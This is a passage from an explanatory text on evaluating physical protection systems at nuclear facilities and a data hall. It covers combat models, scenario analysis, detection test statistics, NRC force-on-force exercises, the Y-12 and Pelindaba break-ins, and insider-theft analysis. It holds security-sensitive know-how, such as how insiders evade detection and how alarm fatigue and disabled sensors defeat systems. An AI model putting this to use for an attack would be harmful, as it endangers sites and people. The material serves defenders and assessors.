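The delay is the better choice for the site as a whole, because the main problem on the dock path is that responders often arrive too late. If the other three responders had to wait a minute for a fourth, P_I on the front path would fall to 0.50 and P_E to 0.46, which is worse than going in with three.

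Even the rule for scoring a fight in which both people die affects P_N. Whitehead and colleagues give an example in which a guard and an intruder shoot at each other, each with a 50 percent chance of hitting, until at least one is hit. The guard's side wins 66.7 percent of the time because a fight in which both die counts as a win. The simple model gives 50 percent because it never removes two people at once.

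### Weapons, cover and arrival times

Real fights are rarely so even. The simple model would give the fuel facility's five guards a 0.89 chance against three intruders, far above the 0.30 that Pavlakos and colleagues calculated. The gap is presumably due in large part to weapons, which their model took into account. They used the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator (BATLE), which dates from 1980, according to *Neutralization and system effectiveness* (Paulus, 1988). Like the simple model, BATLE is a Markov chain, so the chance of the next event depends only on the current state of the fight. It also accounts for each weapon's range and rate of fire, and how exposed each person is. Whitehead and colleagues compare a later version to battles of the 1700s, in which both sides stood in line and fired.

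Arrival times can matter as much as weapons. *The ASSESS Neutralization Analysis Module* (Paulus, Jordan and colleagues, 1989) describes a hypothetical site where 11 guards respond to six intruders. Four guards are in position after 90 seconds, but one has no line of fire, so three start the fight. Their P_N is about 0.05. The fight probably ends within 35 seconds, before the next two guards arrive at 150 seconds and the last five at 270.

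The simple model gives a similar result, 0.04, for three against six. Seven of the 11 guards would eventually have a line of fire, and if those seven started together, they would have a 0.68 chance of winning under the same model. With four responders against two thieves, P_N is 0.92 if all four arrive together, 0.81 if they arrive in two pairs, and 0.67 if they arrive one at a time and each fight ends before the next responder arrives. Waiting for everyone is therefore attractive when thieves still have to leave with what they took, but it may give saboteurs the time they need to finish.

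*Report on Project Action Sheet PP05 Task 3* (Snell, 2013) describes a simpler spreadsheet that the IAEA's international training course uses to teach the effects of numbers, weapons and arrival times. It fits a curve to a limited set of BATLE results, counting one handgun as two batons and one automatic rifle as two handguns, and ignores range and cover. Snell notes that nobody has validated the spreadsheet, so its results are weak evidence about a real site.

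### The four steps of scenario analysis

Path analysis assumes that the response goes roughly to plan. Scenario analysis also covers the decisions responders make during a particular attack. The IAEA divides scenario analysis into four steps, which come from a research project with case studies of a nuclear power plant, an irradiator facility and the transport of radioactive material (IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities*, 2019).

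1. Identify the classes of scenario to analyze. At the data hall, the thieves might come in one team or two, by day or by night, with or without a diversion, and with or without inside help. That makes 16 classes.
2. Develop detailed scenarios for the classes that matter most. They should be as challenging as the official adversary could practicably make them, and analysts often build them around the most vulnerable path.
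3. Review the scenarios and select the final ones. The reviewers check that each is credible and within the adversary's defined capabilities, and that together they cover the purpose of the evaluation.
4. Determine how well the system performs against them, using tabletop exercises, simulations, live tests or a combination.

The next table applies some invented complications to the front path, with three responders and two thieves.

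| What happens | P_I | P_N | P_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response goes to plan | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.54 |
| One responder leaves to investigate a diversion | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A diversion delays all three by 60 seconds | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.39 |
| The radios fail for the whole attack in 20 percent of cases | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.43 |

If each message has a 0.8 chance of getting through, independent of the others as EASI assumes, P_I is 0.64. If messages fail because a single fault disables the radios throughout the attack, P_I is only 0.56, because later alarms can't reach anyone either.

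If the two thieves separate, two responders might follow one and the third responder the other. Their chance of stopping both would be 0.833 × 0.5, or about 0.42. If all three responders stayed together and confronted the thieves one after the other, they would have a 0.88 chance of winning both fights, but the second thief might have left by then. A path analysis can't help the commander choose, because it covers only one path at a time.

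Pavlakos and colleagues also ran four detailed scenarios at their fuel facility, with diversions in two of them and insiders in two. The system stopped the attack between 0 and 38 percent of the time. Success often depended on whether enough guards reached the same place at the same time, which a single response time doesn't show. The results also depended on guard procedures, so the owner might improve the results without buying equipment.

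Modeling in such detail takes a lot of work. Pavlakos and colleagues found that building a general model of the guards' behavior took too much effort, even for a small facility. Their example reactor had 135 possible sequences of targets, each with many possible paths. They therefore recommended searching the whole site with a path model first and then examining the worst cases in detail. *Neutralization for SAVI Evaluation of Security System Effectiveness* (Harris, Goldman and colleagues, 1989) proposed a similar procedure, which builds the most credible scenario on the most vulnerable path and then simulates the fight in BATLE.

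### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people move figures or icons representing guards and intruders around a map, a scale model or a computer display. A moderator tells each side what it would know at that point, and the commanders decide what to do. Expert judgment, tables or simple rules determine who wins each fight, so the exercise's estimate of P_N can't be more accurate than those methods.

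A tabletop exercise is good for testing plans and decisions. It can easily reveal, for example, that two supervisors each expected the other to cover the loading dock, or that the police and the guards have no radio channel in common. Snell recommends holding a detailed tabletop exercise before any combat simulation to check that the scenario is valid and that the responders would behave as the security plan requires.

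An exercise can estimate either P_E or P_N, and analysts have to be clear about which. Players often use a random number at each sensor to decide whether it detects the intruders. The share of attacks that the defenders defeat then estimates P_E, because it already includes the attacks nobody noticed in time. To estimate P_N, the players can start from a detection at the critical detection point. If the owner of the data hall mistook a P_E of 0.54 for P_N and multiplied it by P_I again, the result would be 0.37 instead of 0.54.

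### Simulations with and without people

*Discrete-Event Simulation for the Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Jordan, Snell and colleagues, 1998) lists six levels of realism. The lowest uses single values for detection, delay and response time. At the highest, dozens of people may each play a guard or an intruder in real time, which makes every run expensive. The researchers built a prototype to provide a level of realism between these extremes.

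The prototype represented a building as a network of points, such as doors, with travel times between them. A discrete-event simulation jumped from one event to the next, such as from an intruder reaching a door to a guard reaching the corridor. At each point, the program checked whether a sensor detected the intruder and whether a guard was there. If the two sides met, it drew the outcome at random from probabilities set for that location. A person could take over as commander and redirect the guards from a console. Guards and intruders could chase or run from each other, but they could not yet cooperate with their own side, which limited what the program could show about tactics.

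In JCATS, a military simulation that US nuclear sites adopted, people control the guards and intruders on a three-dimensional model of the site. The software calculates the outcome of each shot from tables of hit and kill probabilities. The players can adapt and surprise each other, but the results depend on who is playing. According to Snell, a skilled computer game player can sometimes beat better military tacticians.

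Other programs control both sides automatically. Byrum and colleagues describe tools that run hundreds of simulated attacks and estimate P_E directly as the share the defenders win. An analyst can then change one thing, such as a guard post, and run the same attack again. Automated simulation is therefore particularly useful for comparing designs, since an error that affects both equally may matter less to the comparison than to either result alone.

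More recent work links security simulations to models of the plant itself. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) connected its risk-modeling software, EMRALD, to physical security simulation tools. The plant and threat it used were hypothetical, and the threat was not based on performance testing. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital twin, a virtual nuclear plant that exchanges data in real time with a physics-based reactor simulator. Physical security testing is one of its intended uses. A digital twin could show what happens to a reactor after a saboteur damages a pump, which a combat simulation alone cannot, but modeling the plant in more detail doesn't make the simulated guards behave more realistically.

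There is little public evidence that these simulations predict the results of fights. Snell says that analysts must check a simulation against force-on-force exercises (staged attacks by a mock adversary) before using its results. They can compare the number of casualties and the times of particular events as well as who won. He says these checks are usually informal because there are so few exercises. Suppose a simulation gives a P_N of 0.9 but the true value is 0.6. The responders would still win three exercises in a row 22 percent of the time, so three wins would be only weak support for the simulation.

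The UK regulator, ONR, considers simulation an optional addition to traditional methods. It wants operators to verify that the software calculates reliably and to keep the performance data up to date. It also accepts that the cost may be hard to justify at low-risk sites.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Fewer guards may fight than are on the roster, although analysts often assume that every responder will fight at full strength. In the example by Paulus and colleagues, three of the site's 14 guards have to stay at their posts, and four of the 11 who respond never get a line of fire. The module also lets analysts subtract guards whom the intruders divert or kill on the way. According to the module, poorly trained or inexperienced guards might not fire at all.

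Training is harder to represent. According to Snell, analysts usually assume the responders are at least as well trained as the adversary and give both sides the same shooting ability. He calls this conservative because better-trained responders would do better than calculated, but that holds only if the assumption is true, which is doubtful for civilian guards facing attackers with military training. If each responder at the data hall were half as likely as each thief to remove the next opponent, P_N for three responders against two thieves would fall from 0.775 to 0.52, and P_E on the front path would fall from 0.54 to 0.36.

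A more detailed simulation can make this kind of error harder to notice because its result looks precise. Ten thousand runs of the simple model would estimate the 0.775 to within about 0.01, but changing the assumption about training changes the result by 0.25. Snell warns that hundreds of automated runs may be more precise than a few runs with trained players, yet less accurate. Small samples can also mislead. If responders win all N runs, he suggests reporting (N + 0.5) / (N + 1) instead of 1, which gives 0.98 for 20 wins out of 20 and 0.75 for a single win.

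The choice of scenarios can bias the result before anyone runs a simulation. IAEA guidance allows facility managers to help review and select them, and the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, says UK operators carry out their own vulnerability assessments. Operators know their sites best, so excluding them would lose information, but they have a reason to judge the attacks that are hardest to stop implausible. If a site's P_E is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 in three scenarios, dropping the last one raises the reported minimum from 0.3 to 0.7.

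The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring certain classes of scenario and asking for a written reason whenever the operator rejects one. The IAEA also suggests using outside experts, such as a military or police team, to play the adversary in live tests. Such a team could help write the scenarios too. ONR's paper includes the argument that software can remove some of the subjectivity of expert opinion. This is true of the repeated calculations, but someone still has to choose the attack and the inputs.

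### Legal limits on the use of force

The IAEA says a neutralization analysis should take legal requirements into account. Whitehead and colleagues recommend recording the rules of engagement for each group of responders, including whether its members can act on their own judgment or need an order, and when they may use deadly force. In most engagement models, both sides start fighting as soon as they meet, but the responders may not be legally allowed to do so.

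If responders have to give a warning first, the intruders may act before them. Suppose that in the simple model the responders always lose one person at the start because of this. Three responders facing two intruders then have the same chance of winning as two responders would, so P_N falls from 0.775 to 0.50, and P_E on the front path falls from 0.54 to 0.35.

A ban on deadly force to protect property would change the estimate more fundamentally, because P_N would then depend largely on how the thieves react. If 40 percent of thieves surrender or flee empty-handed when confronted, and responders can physically stop 30 percent of the others, P_N is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The 40 percent figure depends on the thieves' motivation, so guards who are adequate against ordinary thieves could be nearly useless against people willing to fight.

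Some guards are allowed only to observe and call the police, and this may be true of private guards at data centers. In that case, an analyst should base both P_I and P_N on the police. Thieves on the front path at the data hall need 390 seconds, so if the police took 960 seconds to arrive, as in the earlier response example, they would almost never interrupt the theft, however well they could fight.

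## Testing equipment, people and the whole system

The detection probabilities, delay times and response times in the data hall example were invented, but a real owner has to get these values from tests. Tests can also reveal problems that no calculation would, such as an operator who silences alarms without looking at the cameras.

### From operability checks to mock attacks

Tests range from the cheapest, which cover one device and can take place every week, to the most expensive, which cover the whole site and may take place once every three years.

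| Test | Example at the data hall | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operability check | A technician opens the dock door and an alarm appears | How often the sensor would miss an intruder |
| Performance test of one component | Testers cross the dock yard many times in different ways | Whether the operator would believe the alarm |
| Limited-scope test of people | An evaluator triggers an alarm and watches what the operator does | Whether responders would arrive in time |
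| Barrier test | A team breaks through a copy of the hall door | How fast the team would be under stress, after other tasks |
| Response-time test | Responders run to the hall after a test alarm | Whether they would win the fight |
| Force-on-force exercise | A mock adversary team attacks the site | How often the result would be the same |

According to the IAEA, tests of single components are easy to repeat and score, but they don't cover the connections between components. So it also recommends testing combinations, for example by checking whether a sensor responds, the operator assesses the alarm correctly and the responders get the message. Such a test costs far less than a mock attack and covers the steps that most often involve people.

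The IAEA wants sites to test all equipment at least once a year, and more often if a component is especially important or has failed before. It also wants them to retest after changing equipment or procedures. It suggests bringing in outside breaching experts to test barriers. When sites test response times, it wants the responders to come from the ordinary roster and not to know the scenario beforehand.

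### A sample test plan for motion sensors

One of the IAEA's sample plans tests the motion sensors in a room that holds nuclear material. The room has six sensors, and the planners have drawn three paths from the door to the storage rack. The system passes if at least two sensors detect the tester, whether walking or crawling, before the tester reaches the rack.

1. A guard stands outside the door to watch the room in place of the sensors, and stays until the system is back to normal.
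2. The tester stands just inside the door and keeps still for at least 20 seconds. Observers stay outside so that they don't set off the sensors themselves.
3. The tester walks slowly along the first path and tries to touch the rack undetected.
4. The operator announces each alarm by radio and names the sensor, and the observers note it on a worksheet.
5. The tester crawls along the same path, and the observers record the alarms again.
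6. The team repeats the walk and the crawl on the other two paths, then adds up the alarms for each sensor.

The worksheet is more informative than the pass mark. If sensor 4 never responds but two others always do, the room passes, but the worksheet still shows the owner that sensor 4 may be dead or badly aimed.

But the operator knows a test is under way and so has no reason to dismiss an alarm. The plan therefore measures only the chance that the sensors respond, which is one part of P_D. It also includes only six trials.

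### How many trials are enough

Suppose a sensor detects each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it detects n attempts in a row is pⁿ. If p were 0.90, the sensor would detect 29 in a row only 4.7 percent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. A sensor that does so is therefore probably better than that, and statisticians say the result supports a P_D of at least 0.90 at 95 percent confidence. In general, the number of trials has to satisfy

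pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

| Trials, with no misses | Lowest P_D the result supports at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

The IAEA gives the same figures of 29 and 59 trials, and smaller ones for lower confidence levels. In its sample plan for a biometric hand reader, an impostor tries 15 times, and the reader fails the test if it accepts any attempt. Fifteen rejections support a rejection probability of at least 0.88 at 85 percent confidence. The six trials in the motion sensor plan support a much weaker claim, so that plan is better for finding gaps in coverage than for estimating P_D.

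Each extra nine requires about ten times as much testing. At five minutes per trial, 29 trials take about two and a half hours and 299 take about 25. An analyst who enters a P_D of 0.99 in a path calculation should be able to cite the records of those 25 hours of testing.

A rule that allows no misses also fails many good sensors. A sensor with a true P_D of 0.95 would pass the 29-trial test only 23 percent of the time, even though it exceeds the 0.90 the owner needs. The IAEA considers the rule practical only when the true value is close to 1. Otherwise, the owner can run more trials and allow some misses. One miss in 46 trials or two in 61 also supports a P_D of 0.90. But the observed detection rate has to be higher than the required P_D. Detecting 85 of 100 attempts supports a P_D of only about 0.78.

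The owner has to choose the number of trials beforehand and keep any failures in the results. A sensor with a true P_D of 0.90 has a 5 percent chance of passing the 29-trial test on one attempt, but a 21 percent chance if testers repeat the test up to five times until it passes. The confidence level also applies only to the conditions tested.

Measuring response time also takes repeated drills. The data hall's responders take 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 90. After nine drills, the owner's estimate of the average would have a margin of error of about 70 seconds either way at 95 percent confidence. An average of 360 seconds would reduce P_I on the front path from 0.69 to 0.50, so nine drills might not be enough to tell an acceptable site from a poor one. With 36 drills, the margin would shrink to about 30 seconds.

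The results go into the data library. A useful entry includes the date, who recorded the data, the test conditions, and the reason for any missing results. Sites can combine their results with those of similar sites, but this makes sense only if the equipment and its settings are alike. They can also use results from tests that maintenance staff already carry out. Sites need to remove old entries or repeat the tests, because Aragon and colleagues expect performance to decline with age.

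### How force-on-force exercises work at US nuclear plants

The NRC inspects each nuclear power plant with a mock attack on a three-year cycle. The procedure it used in 2025 had two phases, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

In the first phase, inspectors walked around the site, counted the defenders and their positions, and ran tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command.

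In the second phase, a mock adversary force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The plant needed two guard forces, one to take part in the exercise and one to protect the plant during it. Laser equipment and other simulations replaced live weapons and explosives.

These exercises also need controllers, who keep the players safe, introduce simulated events and decide what to do if the exercise departs from the plan. Evaluators record what the players do. The IAEA recommends a lead controller, assistants for each part of the test, and a separate controller for the people playing the adversary.

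The NRC scored each exercise in one of four ways:

- Effective: the guards carried out their strategy as the approved plans required.
- Marginal: the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set but not all of it. At the invented cooling plant, they might have reached pump A but not pump B.
- Ineffective: the guards failed to carry out the strategy effectively.
- Indeterminate: an anomaly, such as a serious failure of exercise control, made it impossible to judge the outcome.

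### The record

In 2025, the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, one of them at a fuel facility. It planned two exercises per inspection but canceled three, two because of bad weather and one because of the government shutdown. Of the remaining 33, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with between zero and two each year. The NRC classified all eight as "Green" findings, its lowest level of significance.

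Earlier results were much worse. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). The NRC canceled the program that summer but reinstated it after staff took their objections to the press. Congress made the inspections mandatory in 2005. Lyman, who has criticized the NRC's rules for decades, agrees that plants have improved significantly, but he says 5 to 10 percent still fail each year. With 18 inspections a year, that would mean one or two failures, which fits some recent years but not 2020 or 2024, when there were none.

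The NRC correctly calls the number of ineffective exercises stable, but with so few inspections, a change could easily go unnoticed. If the chance that a plant fails its inspection doubled from 5 to 10 percent, a year with 18 inspections would still have a 73 percent chance of no more than two failures.

Judging a single plant is even harder. Five exercises without a loss support a success rate of only about 0.55, and at two exercises every three years, a plant needs more than six years to complete five. Many of the guards and some of the equipment will have changed by then. If the 33 exercises from 2025 were a fair sample, they support an average success rate of at least 0.78, but the weakest plant could be well below the average.

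### Notice, artificial rules and the changes of 2026

Plants know when an exercise is coming because they have to host the inspectors and staff two guard forces. Safety also requires some notice, because armed guards who mistook the exercise for a real attack could kill someone. An announced exercise therefore measures how well a plant performs when it is ready. Managers have time to fix broken cameras, while a real attacker can wait for a night when several are out of order. Lyman points out that plants in the 1990s strengthened their security before the tests and that nearly half of them still failed.

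Exercises also have artificial rules, such as time-outs and simulated explosions, which can favor either side. A guard who can't really be shot may take more risks than usual, but so may an attacker. NRC staff acknowledge the problem in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) and partly blame the scoring. They thought the words "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. They proposed dropping both words and no longer treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. Plants would still have to correct the weaknesses an exercise revealed.

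The staff also proposed letting plants write their own scenarios. The NRC would choose the targets, the directions of attack and the adversary's capabilities, and would have to approve the finished scenarios. The staff planned two further changes that did not need the commissioners' approval. They would evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many of the official adversary's capabilities a scenario could combine. They would also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and use other inspections to look for the corresponding weaknesses.

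Both changes could make exercises more realistic, because a scenario that uses every permitted capability at once may not resemble any plausible attack. But they also mean that winning an exercise no longer shows that a plant could defeat the whole design basis threat. The law requires exercises to simulate that threat "to the maximum extent practicable", so how closely they must do so depends on what the NRC considers practicable. The industry has a financial interest in that decision, as it does in how the threat itself is defined.

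The staff wanted to keep two exercises in each inspection because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack, and an artificial event has more influence on the result. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, the commissioners approved the new approach to scoring and scenarios but allowed only one NRC-run exercise per inspection, along with an inspection of one that the plant runs itself. When the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises and observe a single one run by the plant. The commissioners also told the staff to prepare for a move away from laser equipment and mock adversaries supplied by the NRC.

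The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* quotes Lyman calling the replacement a "stage-managed event". He also considers it legally dubious and notes that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option, which is indeed absent from the staff's paper. The law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results, and a plant has an obvious conflict when it supplies its own mock attackers.

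The NRC answers that its changes preserve the goals of security inspections with about half the resources. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the agency will keep its authority to review and approve scenarios. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. The staff acknowledged several drawbacks, including scenarios of varying quality and the appearance that oversight is less direct and plants are less accountable for fixing problems.

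The argument about the win-or-lose mindset has some merit, because people who fear a bad score have a reason to hide weaknesses. But the score was one of the few results the public could see. Without it, and with fewer exercises, a decline in performance would be harder to notice.

### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, entered the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They cut through three fences and defaced the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for its weapons. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at almost every step after the sensors.

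The guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off near the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, although site rules did not allow officers to assess alarms that way. The camera showed the activists, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists began hammering on the wall, guards assumed they were maintenance workers.

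The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car to take a call from a supervisor and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually secured the scene.

Frequent false and nuisance alarms help to explain why the guards reacted so slowly. The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, mentions reports of as many as 200 false alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes. Y-12 had recently installed a new alarm system but kept old wiring cabinets and sensors, which the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) later found had significantly increased the number of false and nuisance alarms. Officers also told investigators that maintenance workers often turned up at night without warning, although other officials said there was a process for approving such work.

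Several repairs were overdue. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Another device had lost a feature that would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone, and nobody could say how long the feature had been broken. Y-12's periodic tests had missed the fault because testers did only an operability check, confirming that the device was sending a "feed", when a performance test was needed.

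The Department of Energy required sites to start repairs of critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category that allowed delays. Until the cameras were repaired, the site relied on temporary measures, such as sending a guard to look. An official admitted that these measures could become permanent. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures. A path analysis can do this, provided that someone enters the actual condition of the equipment rather than the condition described in the security plan.

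Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the weapons complex, largely because of quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Two months before the break-in, a federal assessment found that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. If sensors respond to 95 percent of intruders but guards correctly assess only one alarm in ten, P_D is about 0.1. An evaluator who triggered an alarm unannounced and timed how long someone took to look would probably have exposed the problem for very little money.

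The DOE Office of Inspector General had also reported in 2004 that guards may have seen the scenarios for a performance test in advance, and it had received information about similar problems going back to the 1980s. After the break-in, inspectors came to check whether security had improved, and one of them found a copy of a guard test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it, the office reported. The department had to rewrite the test.

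Detection and response failed during the break-in, even though the site had tested its alarm system shortly before. The activists never got into the building, so the break-in doesn't show that thieves could have stolen uranium.

### The raid on Pelindaba

In November 2007, two armed groups broke into Pelindaba, South Africa's main nuclear research center, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. The fullest public account is the Center for Public Integrity's *A break-in at a South African nuclear complex alarms Washington* (2015). It relies partly on people familiar with a private investigator's confidential report, so it is secondhand on some important points.

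The groups cut through the perimeter fence in two places. One group disabled alarms and some of the fence's power, walked about three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control center and broke in. An off-duty firefighter was there because his fiancée was covering a colleague's shift. Her dog barked, he saw the intruders, and she phoned for help. The intruders shot him in the chest and fled. He survived. Security forces never confronted either group, and nobody has been charged. The site fired two guards who should have been watching the cameras.

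People still disagree about what the raiders wanted. The investigator concluded that they had inside help and special training and were probably after the uranium. The South African government called it a burglary. Leaked intelligence files described in Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* blamed China and rejected the theory that terrorists wanted to build a bomb. The IAEA sent experts, who found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat and considered the site's existing upgrade plan an "appropriate basis" for protection. IAEA rules required the South African government to clear the statement of these findings.

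No P_I or P_E for Pelindaba is public, so the raid can't show that a particular score was wrong, but it does show how a calculation could go wrong there. The usual formula treats sensors as independent, but someone who knows the system may be able to disable several at once, reducing all their detection probabilities to zero. The alarm that ended the raid came from a dog and a phone call, which no analyst would have counted. A favorable review of an upgrade plan also doesn't test what has been installed. When a reporter visited Pelindaba twice in 2014, after an upgrade financed partly by the United States, the fingerprint scanners at the entrance weren't working, and a guard waved the reporter through both times.

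## Analysing insiders and attacks that combine hacking with break-ins

The calculations for the data hall assumed that the thieves start outside the fence. If the thief is instead a technician whose badge opens the building and the hall, sensors at the fence, doors and corridor detect nothing unusual. The first useful alarm comes at the storage, 180 seconds before the thief has the drives, but responders need 300 seconds. EASI gives a P_I of 0.11 in this case, compared with 0.69 for outsiders on the front path. If the technician's job includes removing drives for repair, the theft may not set off any alarm.

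The IAEA's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes an insider's advantage to access, authority and knowledge. One of these may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the site might have the authority to issue a false delivery order, and honest staff would then send the material out.

Insiders can also choose their moment, such as a maintenance shutdown or an evacuation, and spread the act over months. They might disable one device, wait to see whether anybody notices, and continue only if nobody does. Such an attack has no fixed sequence of tasks and no useful count of the seconds remaining, which is why the guide says a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant".

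The response also differs, depending on whether the insider is violent. Guards have to treat a violent insider like any other attacker. A non-violent one will probably stop when identified, and the IAEA counts that as neutralization, even if all it took was a question from a supervisor. The analysis of non-violent insiders is therefore mainly about whether anyone would notice them in time. The guide also covers unwitting insiders, who help an attacker without knowing it, for example by clicking on a malicious link.

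### How often insiders are involved

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, bulk material disappeared without anyone noticing, which also suggests that insiders were involved. Disgruntled workers also committed many of the known acts of sabotage. In 1982, for example, an insider set off explosives on a reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg plant, which had not yet started operating.

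Insiders are less common in open attacks than in thefts. According to CRDF Global's *The Enduring Need to Protect Nuclear Material from Insider Threats*, only 3 of 40 physical attacks on nuclear facilities involved insiders, partly because terrorist groups risk exposure when they try to recruit them. This is compatible with the finding on thefts, since stealing material quietly requires access that storming a gate does not. Neither finding measures how likely a particular employee is to turn against a site, and both leave out undiscovered thefts.

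Because nuclear cases are so rare, *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) examined 62 crimes by employees, mostly at organizations such as banks, airlines and armored-car companies. Insiders worked with outsiders in 32 cases, alone in 18 and only with other insiders in 12. Guards committed 41 percent of the crimes against guarded targets, so an estimate of P_N that counts every guard as a defender may be too high. These figures are not forecasts, because the researchers chose cases that resembled possible nuclear crimes and none of the organizations had security comparable to a nuclear site's.

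### The IAEA's method for a sudden theft

An annex to the IAEA's 2025 evaluation guidance describes a tabletop method for insiders. Analysts group staff by what they can reach and do, then start with the group that poses the greatest threat to a given target, because much of that analysis also applies to the other groups. The annex uses the example of a technician who wants to steal nuclear material from drums in a locked building.

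1. List the actions the theft requires. The technician has to enter the protected area, enter the storeroom, take the material, leave the storeroom and leave the protected area.
2. Drop the actions that are part of the technician's normal work. Here, these are the two entries.
3. For each remaining action, list the strategies the technician might use, such as concealment or false paperwork, and the measures that might expose each one.
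4. Rate the chance that each strategy triggers suspicion (sensing) and the chance that staff then recognize it as malicious (assessment). The five ratings run from very low (0 to 0.20) to very high (0.81 to 1).
5. Choose the technician's best strategy for each action, describe it in detail and revise the ratings if necessary.
6. Score each action by the lower of its two ratings, and the whole system by its highest action score.

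| Action | Sensing | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the material | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leave the storeroom | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Leave the protected area | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Whole system | | | Moderate |

As with the verbal ratings of outside attacks, taking the lower rating overstates detection at each action, and taking the highest score understates it overall. Replacing each rating with the middle of its range gives detection probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.15 for the three actions, and the chance that at least one exposes the thief is 1 − (0.75 × 0.65 × 0.85) = 0.59. That is still "moderate", so the errors roughly cancel here, but they might not at a site with ten layers. The ranges are also wide, so the result varies from 0.43 using their lower ends to 0.75 using their upper ends.

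The same method works for sabotage, except that a saboteur doesn't have to carry anything out, so searches at the exit may not help.

### Thefts spread over months

Someone who takes a little at a time is harder to notice on each occasion but gives the site more occasions to notice. The IAEA combines the chances of detection when the thief takes something, when staff check the inventory and when the thief leaves with the goods. If these are a, c and e, and the events happen l, m and n times, then

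Total P_D = 1 − (1 − a)^l × (1 − c)^m × (1 − e)^n

Suppose an employee steals 100 computer parts from a storeroom, one at a time, over a year, and takes them all out of the facility in one trip. Each theft has a 2 percent chance of detection, each of four inventory checks has a 20 percent chance of revealing the loss, and the trip out has a 30 percent chance of discovery. The overall chance of detection is 1 − (0.98¹⁰⁰ × 0.8⁴ × 0.7), or about 0.96.

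This is too optimistic if the same weakness protects the thief every time. At 2 percent per theft, the 100 thefts alone contribute a 0.87 chance of detection. But the storeroom camera may not cover the right shelf. If there is an even chance that it doesn't and so catches no thefts, and it otherwise catches 4 percent of them, the average is still 2 percent per theft, but the chance of catching at least one of the 100 falls to 0.49.

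A year-end inventory check may come after the thief has taken enough material, and it may reveal a shortage but not who caused it. Material that staff handle as powder or liquid is especially vulnerable to this kind of theft. Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* traces nearly all known seizures of stolen weapons-usable material to plants that process it in bulk.

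### Vetting, compartments and the two-person rule

Vetting starts before employment, with checks on a person's identity, qualifications and trustworthiness. The IAEA recommends repeating the trustworthiness check during employment, since debts, grievances or threats may arise after hiring. Vetting reduces the number of insiders but does nothing to stop one who is already at work, so, like deterrence, it affects the likelihood of an attack more than P_E. It also misses some people, as three of the organizations that Hoffman and colleagues studied had thoroughly screened the employees who later committed the crimes. One of those employees had worked for the same organization for 17 years.

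Compartments limit what one person can reach, and can restrict rooms, duties, working hours or information. With separation of duties, for instance, the employee who moves a drive doesn't also keep the record of its location. Inventory checks depend on this separation because they compare the shelf with the record, and a thief who controls both can make them match.

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear institute in Russia, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, he had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing, accounting for and handing out the material.

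Under the two-person rule, nobody works alone with the target. Both people need a clear view of each other and of the target, and enough training to recognize a wrong action. A clerk who watches a technician replace a drive may not know whether it was the right drive. The IAEA also warns that long friendship can make partners complacent, and recommends rotating them. The rule also needs to be enforced. A Nevada bank in the study by Hoffman and colleagues barred employees from opening the vault alone, but a supervisor did so at night and robbed it.

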